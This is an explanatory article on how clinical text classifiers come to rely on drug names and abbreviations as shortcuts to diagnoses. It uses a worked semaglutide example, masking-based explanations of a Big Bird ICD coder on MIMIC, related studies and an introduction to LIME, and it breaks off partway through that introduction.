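# Drug names and abbreviations as shortcuts to diagnoses in clinical text classifiers, and how to detect them

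## What a drug name or an abbreviation tells a classifier, and when relying on it is a shortcut

A clinical text classifier is a program that assigns one or more labels, such as diagnoses, to a clinical note. Researchers build these programs because much medical information exists only as free text. In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) describe notes in which physicians record a patient's presentation, diagnosis and treatment, and they point out that some diseases never receive a standardized code. Finding those diseases by hand means reading very long records.

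A classifier can also reach the right label in a way nobody intended. Clinical notes name treatments, which suggest the diseases they treat, and contain abbreviations such as "PNA" for pneumonia. A classifier that relies on these words can score well while having learned little about what the disease looks like in a patient who has just arrived. Whether that matters depends on what the classifier is for.

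### How a classifier learns from notes

Developers train a classifier on notes paired with their correct labels, which are often the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes that hospitals assign for billing and statistics. The classifier computes a probability for every label, and the training procedure adjusts its weights over thousands of notes to reduce the error between those probabilities and the actual codes. The procedure doesn't specify which words should count, so any pattern that separates notes with a code from notes without it will lower the error.

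Much of the research uses MIMIC, a public family of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. Stremmel and colleagues worked with 11,371 MIMIC discharge summaries and the 50 most common codes, using 8,067 summaries for training and the rest for tuning and testing. A clinician writes the discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay, when the team knows the diagnosis and has given the treatment, so it covers the drugs the team started and stopped, the procedures, and the prescriptions for home. It is written for other clinicians and therefore contains many abbreviations.

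The labels are largely drawn from the same notes that the classifier reads. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* that hospitals finalize ICD codes only after discharge, and that in MIMIC-IV, a recent version of the database, trained staff determine the diagnoses by reviewing the signed notes. If a coder reads that the team treated a patient for a disease and enters its code, the classifier receives the same sentence as its input and the code as its target. High accuracy on such pairs is good evidence that the classifier can find the diagnosis a coder found in the notes, but much weaker evidence that it could diagnose a patient.

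### Treatment cues and plain statements of the diagnosis

A treatment cue is a mention of a drug, procedure or other treatment from which a reader can guess the diagnosis. Unlike a plain statement of the diagnosis, it requires an inference. "Type 2 diabetes, well controlled" names the disease, although a program can still mislabel the patient if the sentence is about the patient's mother or a suspicion that the team later dropped. "Semaglutide 1 mg weekly" establishes only that the patient takes semaglutide. Inferring diabetes from it also depends on who receives the drug and why, which can change.

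Some abbreviations name a diagnosis, and others name a treatment that suggests one. "PNA" means pneumonia. "CABG" stands for coronary artery bypass grafting, an operation, so it is a treatment cue for coronary artery disease. A developer who removes only spelled-out disease names from notes will leave both abbreviations in place.

Clinicians tend to regard drug names and abbreviations as informative. In a clinical review of the passages that most influenced one classifier, Stremmel and colleagues found exact matches with the diagnosis, synonyms (including acronyms), and drugs that doctors always or almost always use for a particular condition. How well such a drug indicates the condition depends mostly on prescribing habits at the time.

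### A worked example: semaglutide before and after weight loss

Semaglutide is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, one of a class of drugs first developed for type 2 diabetes that also reduce body weight. The FDA, the US drug regulator, first approved it on 5 December 2017, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ozempic® (semaglutide) approved in the US* (2017). That month's label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, restricts the drug to improving blood sugar control in adults with type 2 diabetes. On 4 June 2021 the FDA approved semaglutide under the brand name Wegovy for long-term weight management. According to ACP's *Semaglutide injection approved for chronic weight management* (2021), that approval covers adults with a body mass index of at least 30, or at least 27 if they also have a weight-related condition.

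In this invented example, 150 of 1,000 notes from 2019 belong to patients with diabetes. Semaglutide appears in 30 of those 150 notes and in 1 of the other 850. A second set of 1,000 notes comes from some years later, when many people use the drug to lose weight but diabetes is exactly as common as before.

| Invented figures | 2019 | After wide use for weight loss |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetic patients' notes with a mention | 30 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
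| Other patients' notes with a mention | 1 of 850 | 60 of 850 |
| Chance of diabetes, given a mention | 30/31 = 97% | 45/105 = 43% |
| Likelihood ratio of a mention | 170 | 4.25 |

The likelihood ratio in the last row is the share of diabetic patients' notes that mention the drug, divided by the share of other patients' notes that do. It is (30/150) ÷ (1/850) = 170 for 2019 and (45/150) ÷ (60/850) = 4.25 for the later notes. Multiplying the odds of diabetes before reading the note by this ratio gives the odds when the note mentions the drug. The starting odds are 150 to 850, or about 0.176. They rise to 0.176 × 170 ≈ 30 in 2019, which is the 97 percent in the table, and to 0.176 × 4.25 ≈ 0.75 in the later notes, which is 43 percent.

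The ratio separates the strength of the cue from how common the disease is. In a clinic where half the patients have diabetes, a ratio of 4.25 would still give an 81 percent probability of diabetes. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) note in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that a difference in how common a disease is between two places is relatively easy to correct for, at least in simple models. In the semaglutide example, diabetes is equally common before and after. The share of diabetic patients taking the drug rose from 20 to 30 percent, but the ratio fell to a fortieth of its earlier value because more people without diabetes now take it.

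A classifier trained on the 2019 notes, with this mention as its only input, would output a 97 percent probability of diabetes for every note with the drug and 12 percent (120 of 969) for every note without it, until it was retrained. If it labels only the patients with a mention as diabetic, it is correct for 879 of the 1,000 notes from 2019 and 835 of the later ones. Labeling nobody as diabetic would be correct for 850.

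Patients with undiagnosed diabetes have not been prescribed anything for it, so their notes don't mention the drug, and the rule finds none of 150 such patients. The 12 percent is also slightly misleading for them. A missing drug name was weak evidence against diabetes in the training notes because some diabetic patients were on the drug, but before diagnosis it is not evidence either way.

Prescribing records show a real shift similar to the invented one. Fors, Forslund and colleagues (2025), in *Prescribing patterns of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists in the Swedish capital region*, linked pharmacy data to diagnoses for everyone in the Stockholm region who received a drug of this class. In 2019, 82 percent of new users had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. By 2023, obesity was the most common diagnosis, at 47 percent, and the share with neither condition on record had risen from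 8 to 31 percent. By subtraction, roughly 38 percent had diabetes. These figures cover the whole drug class and count dispensed drugs rather than mentions in notes, but a drug name would also have become a weaker cue for diabetes in a classifier.

Checking the brand name would help less than one might expect. Sweden subsidizes Ozempic and similar brands only for type 2 diabetes. Yet Fors and colleagues found that, among new users of subsidized drugs in this class, the share with neither diagnosis rose from 5 to 32 percent.

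*GLP-1/GIP Uptake, Indication, and Access Pathways Among US Adults* (Chaturvedi, Gracner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 percent of adults in a nationally representative US panel had used these or closely related drugs by October 2025, nearly half of them mainly for weight loss. Of the users, 53.6 percent had diabetes, compared with 13.5 percent of the whole panel. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 7, much nearer to the invented 4.25 than to 170. The list of conditions is still growing, and AACE's *FDA Approves Wegovy for Certain Adults With Noncirrhotic MASH* (2025) reports an approval for a liver disease.

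### Shortcuts

Image classifiers can fail in the same way. A classifier may label photographs of cows correctly when the cows stand on grass but fail when one stands on a beach, because it learned to detect grass. Another program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups such cases under the term "shortcut learning".

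They define shortcuts by elimination. Of all the rules a program could apply, only some give correct answers on the training data. Some of those fail on new examples of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on those new examples but fail when the data differ systematically from the training data, whereas the intended solution still works.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had used location. People would have used shape, but both cues fit the training pictures equally well.

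The usual test of a classifier, on a randomly held-back part of the data, cannot reveal a shortcut because that part has the same regularities as the rest. A test on random notes from 2019 would just confirm the 97 percent. Detecting the shortcut requires notes from another period, another hospital or another stage of care.

Geirhos and colleagues give several reasons why training so often produces shortcuts. Any feature that separates the classes will do, the standard loss function drives little further learning once a simple predictor works, and larger datasets usually contain the same regularities as smaller ones. A drug name is a very simple predictor because it is one distinctive word with a fairly stable spelling, whereas the symptoms and laboratory findings of diabetes are scattered over many sentences that doctors phrase differently.

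In clinical notes, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails, or is missing, where people mean to use the model. In *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle*, Nakayama, Matos and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly, only for features with no clinical relation to the prediction, such as the hospital or the imaging equipment. A drug name would almost never count as a shortcut under that definition. The broader definition suits drugs better, since semaglutide remained relevant to diabetes even as its value as a cue fell sharply.

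### Label leakage

Label leakage occurs when a model's input reveals the answer but would not be available when the prediction is needed. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies days later after a cardiac arrest. A model given all the ICD codes from that stay will easily predict the death, but on the first day only the abdominal pain could have been coded. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 92 published MIMIC studies that predicted something within a hospital stay and found that 37 used ICD codes from the same stay as input, although the database's documentation warns against it.

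Treatments leak in the same way, and the usual example is antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis. Definitions of leakage differ in scope, though. *Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, counts anything causally downstream of the target, including treatment decisions, so under that wording every treatment cue leaks, whatever the model is for. The definition by timing is narrower. It allows presentation-time information, meaning what staff know about a patient on arrival, before work-up and treatment. This includes the list of regular medicines a patient may arrive with at the emergency department, even though those drugs are consequences of earlier diagnoses. The same drug would count as leakage if the ward team started it on the third day.

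*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) also argues that the common advice against using information from the future is too crude, and that some leakage is appropriate, depending on how and when the prediction will be used. This seems right, and it helps distinguish the two failures in the semaglutide example. The fall from 97 to 43 percent does not involve leakage, because the drug is already in the chart when the program reads it. Leakage explains the failure on the undiagnosed patient, because the cue that worked in training appears only after the diagnosis.

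### Faithful and plausible explanations

These counts show that the notes contain a cue, but not that a particular classifier uses it. Another classifier trained on the same notes might rely on blood sugar readings instead. To find out which cues a classifier uses, researchers compute attributions, which are scores for how much a word or passage contributed to one prediction. Or they use masking, in which they hide words from the model by deleting them or replacing them with a placeholder, then check whether the prediction changes.

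In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a classifier labels a note as diabetic only because it contains the word "semaglutide". An explanation that highlights thirst, frequent urination and a high glucose reading would convince clinicians but be unfaithful. One that highlights the drug name would be faithful, and a clinician might well find it plausible too, which is partly why treatment cues are hard to notice.

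Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. In their example, a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complex model can be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. For treatment cues, this means that doctors' approval of the highlighted words measures only plausibility.

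### Sound evidence or a copied decision

People disagree about whether a model should use a drug name, even when it clearly does. On one view the drug is sound evidence. A doctor who sees insulin on a new patient's medication list will think of diabetes at once, and nobody would call that cheating. Lasko and colleagues defend this position for process information in general. They observe that a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why, and a pathologist wants to know what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a model should not use such information if it can infer it from its input, and they consider it unproductive to blame the model for not separating the patterns its developers intended from those they did not. They also warn that removing every unstable pattern could be disastrous for performance.

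On the other view, the model is copying a clinician's decision. The drug is in the note because a clinician considered the symptoms, made a diagnosis and wrote a prescription. A model that infers the diagnosis from the prescription adds nothing to the clinician's thinking, and if the clinician was wrong, it repeats the error with high confidence. Lasko and colleagues offer support for this view as well, since they list treatment information among the leaks that developers should prevent.

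The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they usually concern different tasks. Lasko and colleagues describe a 1997 model that estimated how likely hospital patients with pneumonia were to die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was correct under usual care because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The prediction became dangerous only when people wanted to use it to decide whom to send home, since that decision depends on a patient's risk without intensive care. Similarly, a classifier that has learned drug names estimates which diagnosis the clinicians settled on, and for some purposes that is the right thing to estimate.

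A drug mention is fair evidence for some tasks, such as finding patients whom doctors have already diagnosed, whether to recruit them for a trial or to study how their disease progresses. Fors and colleagues took the absence of any earlier diabetes drug as one sign that a prescription might fall outside the approved use. But drug mentions can become less reliable evidence when prescribing habits change. In the invented later notes, a search for semaglutide returns 105 patients, 60 of whom do not have diabetes, and misses another 105 who do.

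Coding a finished stay is also retrospective. The whole record exists by the time the program runs, so using a prescription from the last day is not data leakage. But the program must propose the codes that the record supports, and coding rules may require more evidence than a drug before a diagnosis can be coded.

The objection is strongest when a classifier is used to diagnose a new patient. Its answer is useful only before treatment starts, when a drug for the condition is either absent from the record or left over from an earlier diagnosis. Even symptoms can appear too late to help much. Lasko and colleagues note that a sepsis model is less valuable if it alerts clinicians when the condition is already obvious at the bedside, whether or not anyone has formally recorded it.

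Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance, then check whether each input was available by then, using the time the record system stored it. This is workable for laboratory results and orders, which a hospital stores one at a time. But a discharge summary is a single document stored at the end of the stay, and it contains both the complaint from the first day and the prescriptions from the last. Storage time alone would exclude the whole summary, so a developer who wants to train on these summaries and still build a tool for patients who have just arrived has to separate early information from late within the text.

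## Diagnoses predicted from discharge summaries: amiodarone, NSTEMI and other cues found by masking text

In 2022, Stremmel and colleagues at Optum Labs used masking to find which passages a classifier relied on when choosing among 50 ICD codes for MIMIC discharge summaries. The passages that changed its predictions included a heart-rhythm drug, two inhaled drugs and several abbreviations. Newer models have replaced the classifier, but the masking method works with any program that outputs a probability for each label.

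### The classifier

The classifier was a version of Big Bird, a Transformer language model. A Transformer uses a mechanism called attention to represent each token (a word or a piece of one) in relation to the other tokens in the text. Comparing every token with every other takes much more computation as texts grow, so BERT, the standard model of the time, accepted at most 512 tokens. Big Bird compares each token only with its neighbors, a random selection of other tokens, and a few special tokens that are compared with the whole text. Stremmel and colleagues extended it to 32,768 tokens. They first trained it to fill in hidden words in about 5.5 million charts of Medicare patients, then trained it on the MIMIC summaries to output a probability for each code.

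On MIMIC, the extra input length did not improve results. The long version of Big Bird reached an average precision of 0.693, where 1 means every correct code ranked above every incorrect one. CAML, a 2018 model that detects short word sequences, reached 0.695. The median summary had only about 1,430 tokens, so few summaries needed the extra length.

A comparison among the models with shorter inputs is more relevant to treatment cues. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, had an average precision of 0.490 when it processed only the first 512 tokens of each summary. This rose to 0.648 when it processed the whole summary in overlapping windows and kept the highest prediction for each code. A BERT model trained on clinical notes improved from 0.553 to 0.677 in the same way. A good part of the accuracy therefore came from text beyond the opening. Discharge summaries usually begin with the complaint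 and history and cover treatment and prescriptions later, but the later text also contains laboratory results and often a list of final diagnoses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of treatments.

### Hiding text in blocks

Developers sometimes treat attention weights as an explanation of what a Transformer used. Stremmel and colleagues saw several problems with this. Other researchers had disputed that attention weights explain predictions at all, most pairs of tokens in Big Bird have no direct weight between them, and a single token may be only a fragment of a drug name. Their alternative, the Masked Sampling Procedure, uses nothing but the classifier's inputs and outputs:

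1. Run the classifier on the complete note and record the probability of each code.
2. Divide the note into blocks of 10 tokens.
3. Hide each block with probability P, by putting a placeholder in the position of every token. With P = 0.1, about a tenth of the note disappears.
4. Run the classifier again and record how far the probability of each code fell.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, choosing the blocks afresh each time.
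6. For each block, take the average fall in the rounds that hid it and subtract the average fall in the rounds that left it visible.

The subtraction is necessary because the same rounds also hide other blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a complete note a 0.90 probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In rounds that hide a certain block, the average probability falls by 0.20 to 0.70. In rounds that leave the block visible, it still falls by 0.02 to 0.88 because other text is hidden. The block's score is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18.

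The procedure also uses the bootstrap to compute a p-value for each block. It repeatedly draws a random sample, with replacement, from the results of the rounds that hid the block, and averages each sample. If hardly any of these averages are as small as the average fall over all rounds, the p-value is low, and the block probably affects the prediction more than a random block would. A summary of median length has about 143 blocks, so with a threshold of 0.05 about seven would pass by chance for each code. A low p-value describes only the classifier's behavior on one note, not whether the block makes medical sense.

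The main practical advantage is that longer notes don't require more runs of the classifier. If each block has a probability P = 0.1 of being hidden in a given round, hiding every block about 100 times takes 1,000 rounds for a note of any length, because more blocks are hidden in each round of a longer note.

| | Note of 1,000 tokens | Note of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 10 tokens | 100 | 1,000 |
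| Blocks hidden per round at P = 0.1 | about 10 | about 100 |
| Classifier runs, random masking | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier runs, one block at a time | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The competing method, Sampling and Occlusion, follows the pattern in the last row. It hides one block at a time and uses a language model to vary the neighboring words, so the score depends less on one context. Stremmel and colleagues took 100 samples per block.

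Running time, however, increases with note length because each run takes longer. At P = 0.1, the average time rose from 0.33 minutes for 500 tokens to 6.31 minutes for 1,000. The headline claim of a hundredfold speed-up matches the results at P = 0.5, where random masking took an average of 0.18 hours on 20 MIMIC summaries, compared with 17.81 hours for the rival method. At P = 0.1, the setting that the clinicians later evaluated, random masking took 0.89 hours and was about 20 times faster than the rival method.

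The faster setting also found fewer informative blocks. In a preliminary test, one clinician judged 117 blocks for each value of P and marked 29.9 percent as informative at P = 0.1, 22.2 percent at 0.5 and 8.5 percent at 0.9. The result at 0.9 was not reliably better than the 5.1 percent for randomly chosen blocks. Stremmel and colleagues suggest that light masking better isolates the effect of a single block. Training may also play a part, because Big Bird was trained on charts with 15 percent of the tokens hidden, much less than the 90 percent hidden at P = 0.9.

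Light masking can miss cues that a note repeats. If a note mentions amiodarone in three blocks and any one mention is enough for the classifier, only one round in a thousand hides all three at P = 0.1. Each block then scores close to zero even though the classifier depends on the drug. Discharge summaries are prone to this because they may name a drug in the home medicines, the account of the stay and the prescriptions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a classifier ignores a drug. Testing that requires hiding every mention at once.

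Stremmel and colleagues also scored pairs of blocks in 15 summaries, using 10,000 rounds of masking that hid each pair together about 100 times. They found many pairs, often hundreds of tokens apart, whose joint effect exceeded the sum of their separate effects, and concluded that Big Bird combines information from distant parts of a note. Repeated information in a note would produce the same pattern, because hiding one of two equivalent mentions changes the prediction little unless the other is hidden too.

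### The cues

Stremmel and colleagues printed five blocks that a clinical review had judged informative. All had p-values below 0.001.

| Code | Block | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Subendocardial infarction, initial episode of care | "lovenox bridge nstemi on admission the patient had elevated" | 0.420 |
| Pneumonia, organism unspecified | "pneumonia patient being discharged on maximal copd regimen including" | 0.407 |
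| Respiratory failure, acute | "albuterol and ipra prn his acidosis slowly improved" | 0.282 |
| Aortocoronary bypass status | "al likely improve as pna improves s p cabg complicated" | 0.207 |
| Atrial fibrillation | "consulted amiodarone was held rhythm slowly began to recover she" | 0.186 |

The pneumonia block includes the diagnosis itself. The NSTEMI block appears to as well, since NSTEMI (non-ST segment elevation myocardial infarction) is a type of heart attack and in practice a synonym for the code in its row. But that block also contains Lovenox, a brand of the blood thinner enoxaparin, which doctors often give after such a heart attack, and it ends at "had elevated", probably just before the name of a blood test. The fall of 0.420 came from masking all ten tokens together, so the abbreviation could account for all of it, or the drug could account for part.

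Once a block stands out, a researcher can separate the effects of its words with a few more runs of the classifier, on the note without "lovenox", without "nstemi", and without both. If only the abbreviation matters, hiding the drug will change almost nothing. If each word can replace the other, hiding either one will change little, but hiding both will change a lot. Optum later added an option to mask whole sentences, described in its code documentation, *Long Medical Document LMs* (2022). Clinicians can judge sentences more easily than fragments, but sentences usually contain more words, so it is harder to tell which word was responsible.

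The amiodarone block is the clearest treatment cue of the five. Stremmel and colleagues describe amiodarone as a drug used mostly for atrial fibrillation, though doctors also prescribe it for dangerous rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers. In this note the amiodarone "was held", meaning the team had paused it. The next words suggest they did so because the drug can slow the heart too much. The predicted probability of atrial fibrillation therefore depended partly on a passage about pausing the treatment.

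That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a patient whose amiodarone is paused was taking it for some condition. But a classifier that reacts only to the drug's name, regardless of whether the drug was paused, could produce the same score, as could one that reacts to the word "rhythm". It is also unclear whether the patient was taking amiodarone at home or the team started it during the stay. If the team started it, the drug name would be leakage in a tool for new arrivals.

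The link between the respiratory block and its diagnosis is less direct. "Ipra" is short for ipratropium, which like albuterol opens the airways, and "prn" means "as needed". Both drugs are commonly used in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common cause of respiratory failure. Acidosis, a blood finding, can be a sign that a patient is breathing too little. The block has a single score, although it combines treatment with a finding that a doctor would use to reach a diagnosis. A list of full drug names would catch "albuterol" but miss "ipra".

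Whether a word is a treatment cue depends on the label as well as the word. In the bypass block, "s p" is "s/p", or "status post", with the punctuation stripped, and "s p cabg" means that the patient has had a coronary bypass. The code records exactly that fact, so the block isn't a treatment cue for this code. The same three tokens would be a treatment cue for coronary atherosclerosis, another of the 50 codes. The list also includes a code for long-term use of anticoagulants, for which the name of a blood thinner is close to direct evidence.

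These examples show that the classifier's predictions depended on passages that mentioned drugs. Stremmel and colleagues did not count how many of the top-ranked blocks contained a treatment, so the examples don't show how common this was. The drops in probability are also hard to compare, because each comes from a different note with a different starting probability.

### The blind test

To check whether their method found sensible passages more generally, Stremmel and colleagues sampled 40 summaries from the test set. They ran their method on 20 and Sampling and Occlusion on the other 20, then took the five top-ranked blocks for every code the hospital had assigned. They added randomly chosen blocks as a control. Two clinicians each received 400 blocks per method and marked each block as informative or uninformative for making the diagnosis. They were told the diagnosis but not which method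 had been used.

| Blocks marked informative, out of 400 | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 (18.0%) | 75 (18.8%) |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 (10.3%) | 45 (11.3%) |
| Random blocks | 7 (1.8%) | 10 (2.5%) |

The clinicians agreed on 96 percent of the blocks. This slightly overstates their agreement, because both marked about nine blocks in ten as uninformative, and two people who did so at random would agree about 81 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, here roughly (0.96 − 0.81) ÷ (1 − 0.81). The published value is 0.78, which is good agreement for a judgment of this kind.

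The difference from random blocks is large enough to be convincing. The comparison with the rival method is less convincing because the two methods were applied to different summaries, and one set may have contained plainer statements of the diagnosis. The significance tests also treated the 400 blocks as independent, although many came from the same note.

More than 80 percent of the top-ranked blocks looked uninformative. One possible explanation is the fixed quota of five blocks per code. If a prediction rests on a single decisive passage, the other four blocks will look irrelevant, so at most 20 percent can look informative. The method's lead over its rival was indeed greatest when Stremmel and colleagues counted only the highest-ranked blocks.

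Another explanation is that the classifier did not recognize some of the codes. The test included every code the hospital had assigned, whether or not Big Bird predicted it. Big Bird's average precision was only 0.217 for unspecified anemia, which 14 percent of the summaries had, and 0.199 for tobacco use disorder. When a classifier already gives a code a low probability, hiding text can hardly reduce it, so the ranking of the blocks will be mostly noise. Random variation probably mattered for other codes too. The preliminary test hid each block about 1,000 times, and 29.9 percent of its blocks were informative at the same P, while the blind test hid each block about 100 times. The two tests also used different clinicians and notes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

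For detecting shortcuts, the most important explanation is that Big Bird may have used text that means nothing to a clinician. The layout of one ward's summaries, or a phrase that one surgical team always writes, could predict a code quite well. Developers should worry about such cues, but a clinician would mark these blocks as uninformative, and the blind test cannot distinguish them from noise. A developer could start with the blocks that had a large effect but were marked "uninformative", and check whether similar wording affects the same code in other notes.

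### Why clinical approval does not settle the matter

A mark of "informative" does not settle the question either. The clinicians judged whether a block helped to make the diagnosis, and amiodarone does help. They did not judge whether the block would have existed when a prediction was needed, or whether it described a finding or a colleague's decision. A classifier that relied entirely on drugs and abbreviations could therefore do very well in this test. The clinicians' marks measure plausibility, so only the masking scores are evidence of faithfulness, meaning whether the classifier actually used the block.

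Doctors can find the words a classifier highlights relevant even when its diagnosis is wrong. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPatient, a classifier that compares a new patient with typical earlier patients and highlights the words it used. Two doctors reviewed its highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 admission notes. They considered the highlights mostly relevant for 78 of the 88 diagnoses it had predicted correctly, but also for 50 of the 71 it had predicted wrongly. For example, they found a history of taking the blood thinner Coumadin a plausible cue for atrial fibrillation.

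van Aken and colleagues had also tried to keep late information out. They built their notes from only those sections of MIMIC discharge summaries that contain what staff know at admission, such as the chief complaint and the family history. Treatment cues remained. They asked doctors to classify the 15 words that received the most attention for each of three diagnoses. For sepsis, the list contained mostly symptoms and descriptions of the disease, but also vancomycin, an antibiotic, and Levophed, a drug that raises blood pressure. Patients may well receive both before they reach intensive care. For pneumonia there were no drugs, but "PNA" ranked third and "CAP", for community-acquired pneumonia, fifteenth. Sorting the words by type in this way reveals more about shortcuts than asking whether they are relevant.

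The ProtoPatient study also used masking to check the model's highlights, hiding the top 10 percent of the highlighted tokens, then the top 20 percent, and so on, and measuring how quickly the predictions got worse. A steep decline means that the highlighted words mattered to the predictions. ProtoPatient's highlights did better on this test than those of four other explanation methods, including LIME, but the other methods explained a different classifier.

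### Aspirin, thiamine and other salient phrases

An earlier study, *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* (Gehrmann, Dernoncourt and colleagues, 2018), tested two kinds of classifier on MIMIC discharge summaries and found drug names prominent in one of them. Clinicians read 1,610 summaries and labeled each for ten conditions according to written definitions. Because the labels did not come from billing codes, readers can compare what the classifiers learned with those definitions.

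One type of classifier used cTAKES, a program that finds medical terms in a text and matches them to a standard dictionary. Clinicians restricted the terms to those relevant to each condition, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, made the prediction. The other type was a convolutional neural network, which learns useful phrases of up to five words directly from the text. Gehrmann and colleagues calculated how sensitive each of the network's predictions was to each phrase, which requires access to the network's internals but no masking.

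The paper lists the most important terms for two of the ten conditions. For advanced heart disease, the random forest's list included magnesium and acetylsalicylic acid (aspirin). For alcohol abuse, it included thiamine, a vitamin that hospitals give to heavy drinkers to prevent brain damage. The clinicians had selected all three as relevant terms, so their review did not keep treatment cues out of the classifier's inputs.

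The network's two lists contained procedures, devices and findings, but no drug names. The procedures and devices included bypass surgery, a pacemaker and "status post ICD" (an implanted defibrillator, not the diagnosis codes). Among the findings, several phrases gave an ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat, of 15 to 30 percent. A value of 30 percent or less was part of the definition of advanced heart disease. The network had a higher F1 score on this condition than the random forest, 75 against 65. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

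"CHF", for congestive heart failure, and bypass surgery were prominent cues for both classifiers. Under the written definition, a history of either was explicitly not enough to count as advanced heart disease, because both are too common. The classifiers picked them up anyway, since many patients with the label also had them. The written definition makes it possible to tell that these cues conflict with the label's intended meaning, which is rarely possible with the ICD codes in the Optum experiment.

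Other drugs are legitimate evidence under the same definitions. A summary counted as positive for depression if it recorded an antidepressant prescription, and as positive for chronic pain only if the pain required long-term opioids. A classifier that looked for those drugs would have been at least partly applying the definitions.

The network's list for alcohol abuse also includes the strange entries "Consciousness Alert" and "Drug Reactions Attending", which both read like pieces of a summary's standard headings. They may be accidents of a small dataset, since only 196 of the summaries were positive for alcohol abuse. But some of the blocks that the Optum clinicians found uninformative could contain similar text.

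In Gehrmann and colleagues' study, clinicians rated each phrase from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the phrase directly indicated the condition. A 2 meant that it was related to the condition but did not prove it, and the instructions gave a medication as the example. The network's phrases averaged 2.44 and the random forest's terms 1.9. Unlike the Optum test, this scale separates the drug from the diagnosis, but a drug still scores 2 regardless of when the patient received it.

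### Newer coding models

Big Bird is no longer competitive on this task. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on MIMIC summaries. One was PLM-ICD, which combines a BERT-type model with a separate output for every code. The others were language models that write out a list of codes as text. On the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III, the older release that Stremmel and colleagues also used, PLM-ICD reached an F1 score of 68.1. Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, scored at most 18.2 when given only instructions and examples. Its score rose to 72.6 after training on summaries with their codes, and to 73.6 after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate lists. The long Big Bird had scored about 60 on 50 codes, but with a different split of the data. On the full set of codes, PLM-ICD did better than Qwen3-4B, scoring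 59.7 to its 56.6.

The weak result without training comes from models with at most 4 billion parameters, so it does not apply to the far larger commercial models of 2026. The trained models have the same incentive as Big Bird, because the reinforcement learning reward depends only on how well the list matches the hospital's codes. A correct code receives the same reward whether the model took it from a drug name or a laboratory result.

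Masking works on PLM-ICD without changes because PLM-ICD outputs a score for every code. A model that generates text needs an extra step, such as measuring how likely it is to generate a particular code before and after masking a block. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of scoring to models that generate text from long inputs.

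The Optum group later used such explanations as training data. *XAIQA* (2023) describes a way to generate questions and answers about patients' records from the passages that an explanation method links to each medical code. Experts then don't have to write the pairs by hand, but another model could learn a treatment cue from them. If the top-ranked passage for atrial fibrillation is the one about pausing amiodarone, a model trained on the pair will learn to offer that passage as evidence of the disease.

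## Whether explanation methods reveal the cues: LIME on kidney-stone summaries and tests with planted shortcuts

The two most popular attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. Like the Masked Sampling Procedure, both hide parts of a text and record how the classifier's output changes, but they turn those changes into scores differently. The scores are hard to check on real notes because nobody knows which words the classifier used. Some researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data and test whether a method finds it.

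### How LIME and SHAP score a word

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one prediction at a time:

1. Make many copies of the text and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from the words that are present. Each word's coefficient is its score.

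In symbols, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimize

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M and π(z) = exp(−D(z)²/σ²).

Here z is one copy of the text, and zᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word i and 0 otherwise. The classifier's output is f(z), and D(z) is the copy's distance from the original. A small σ makes the weight π fall quickly with distance. LIME also limits the formula to a few words, often ten, so people can read it.

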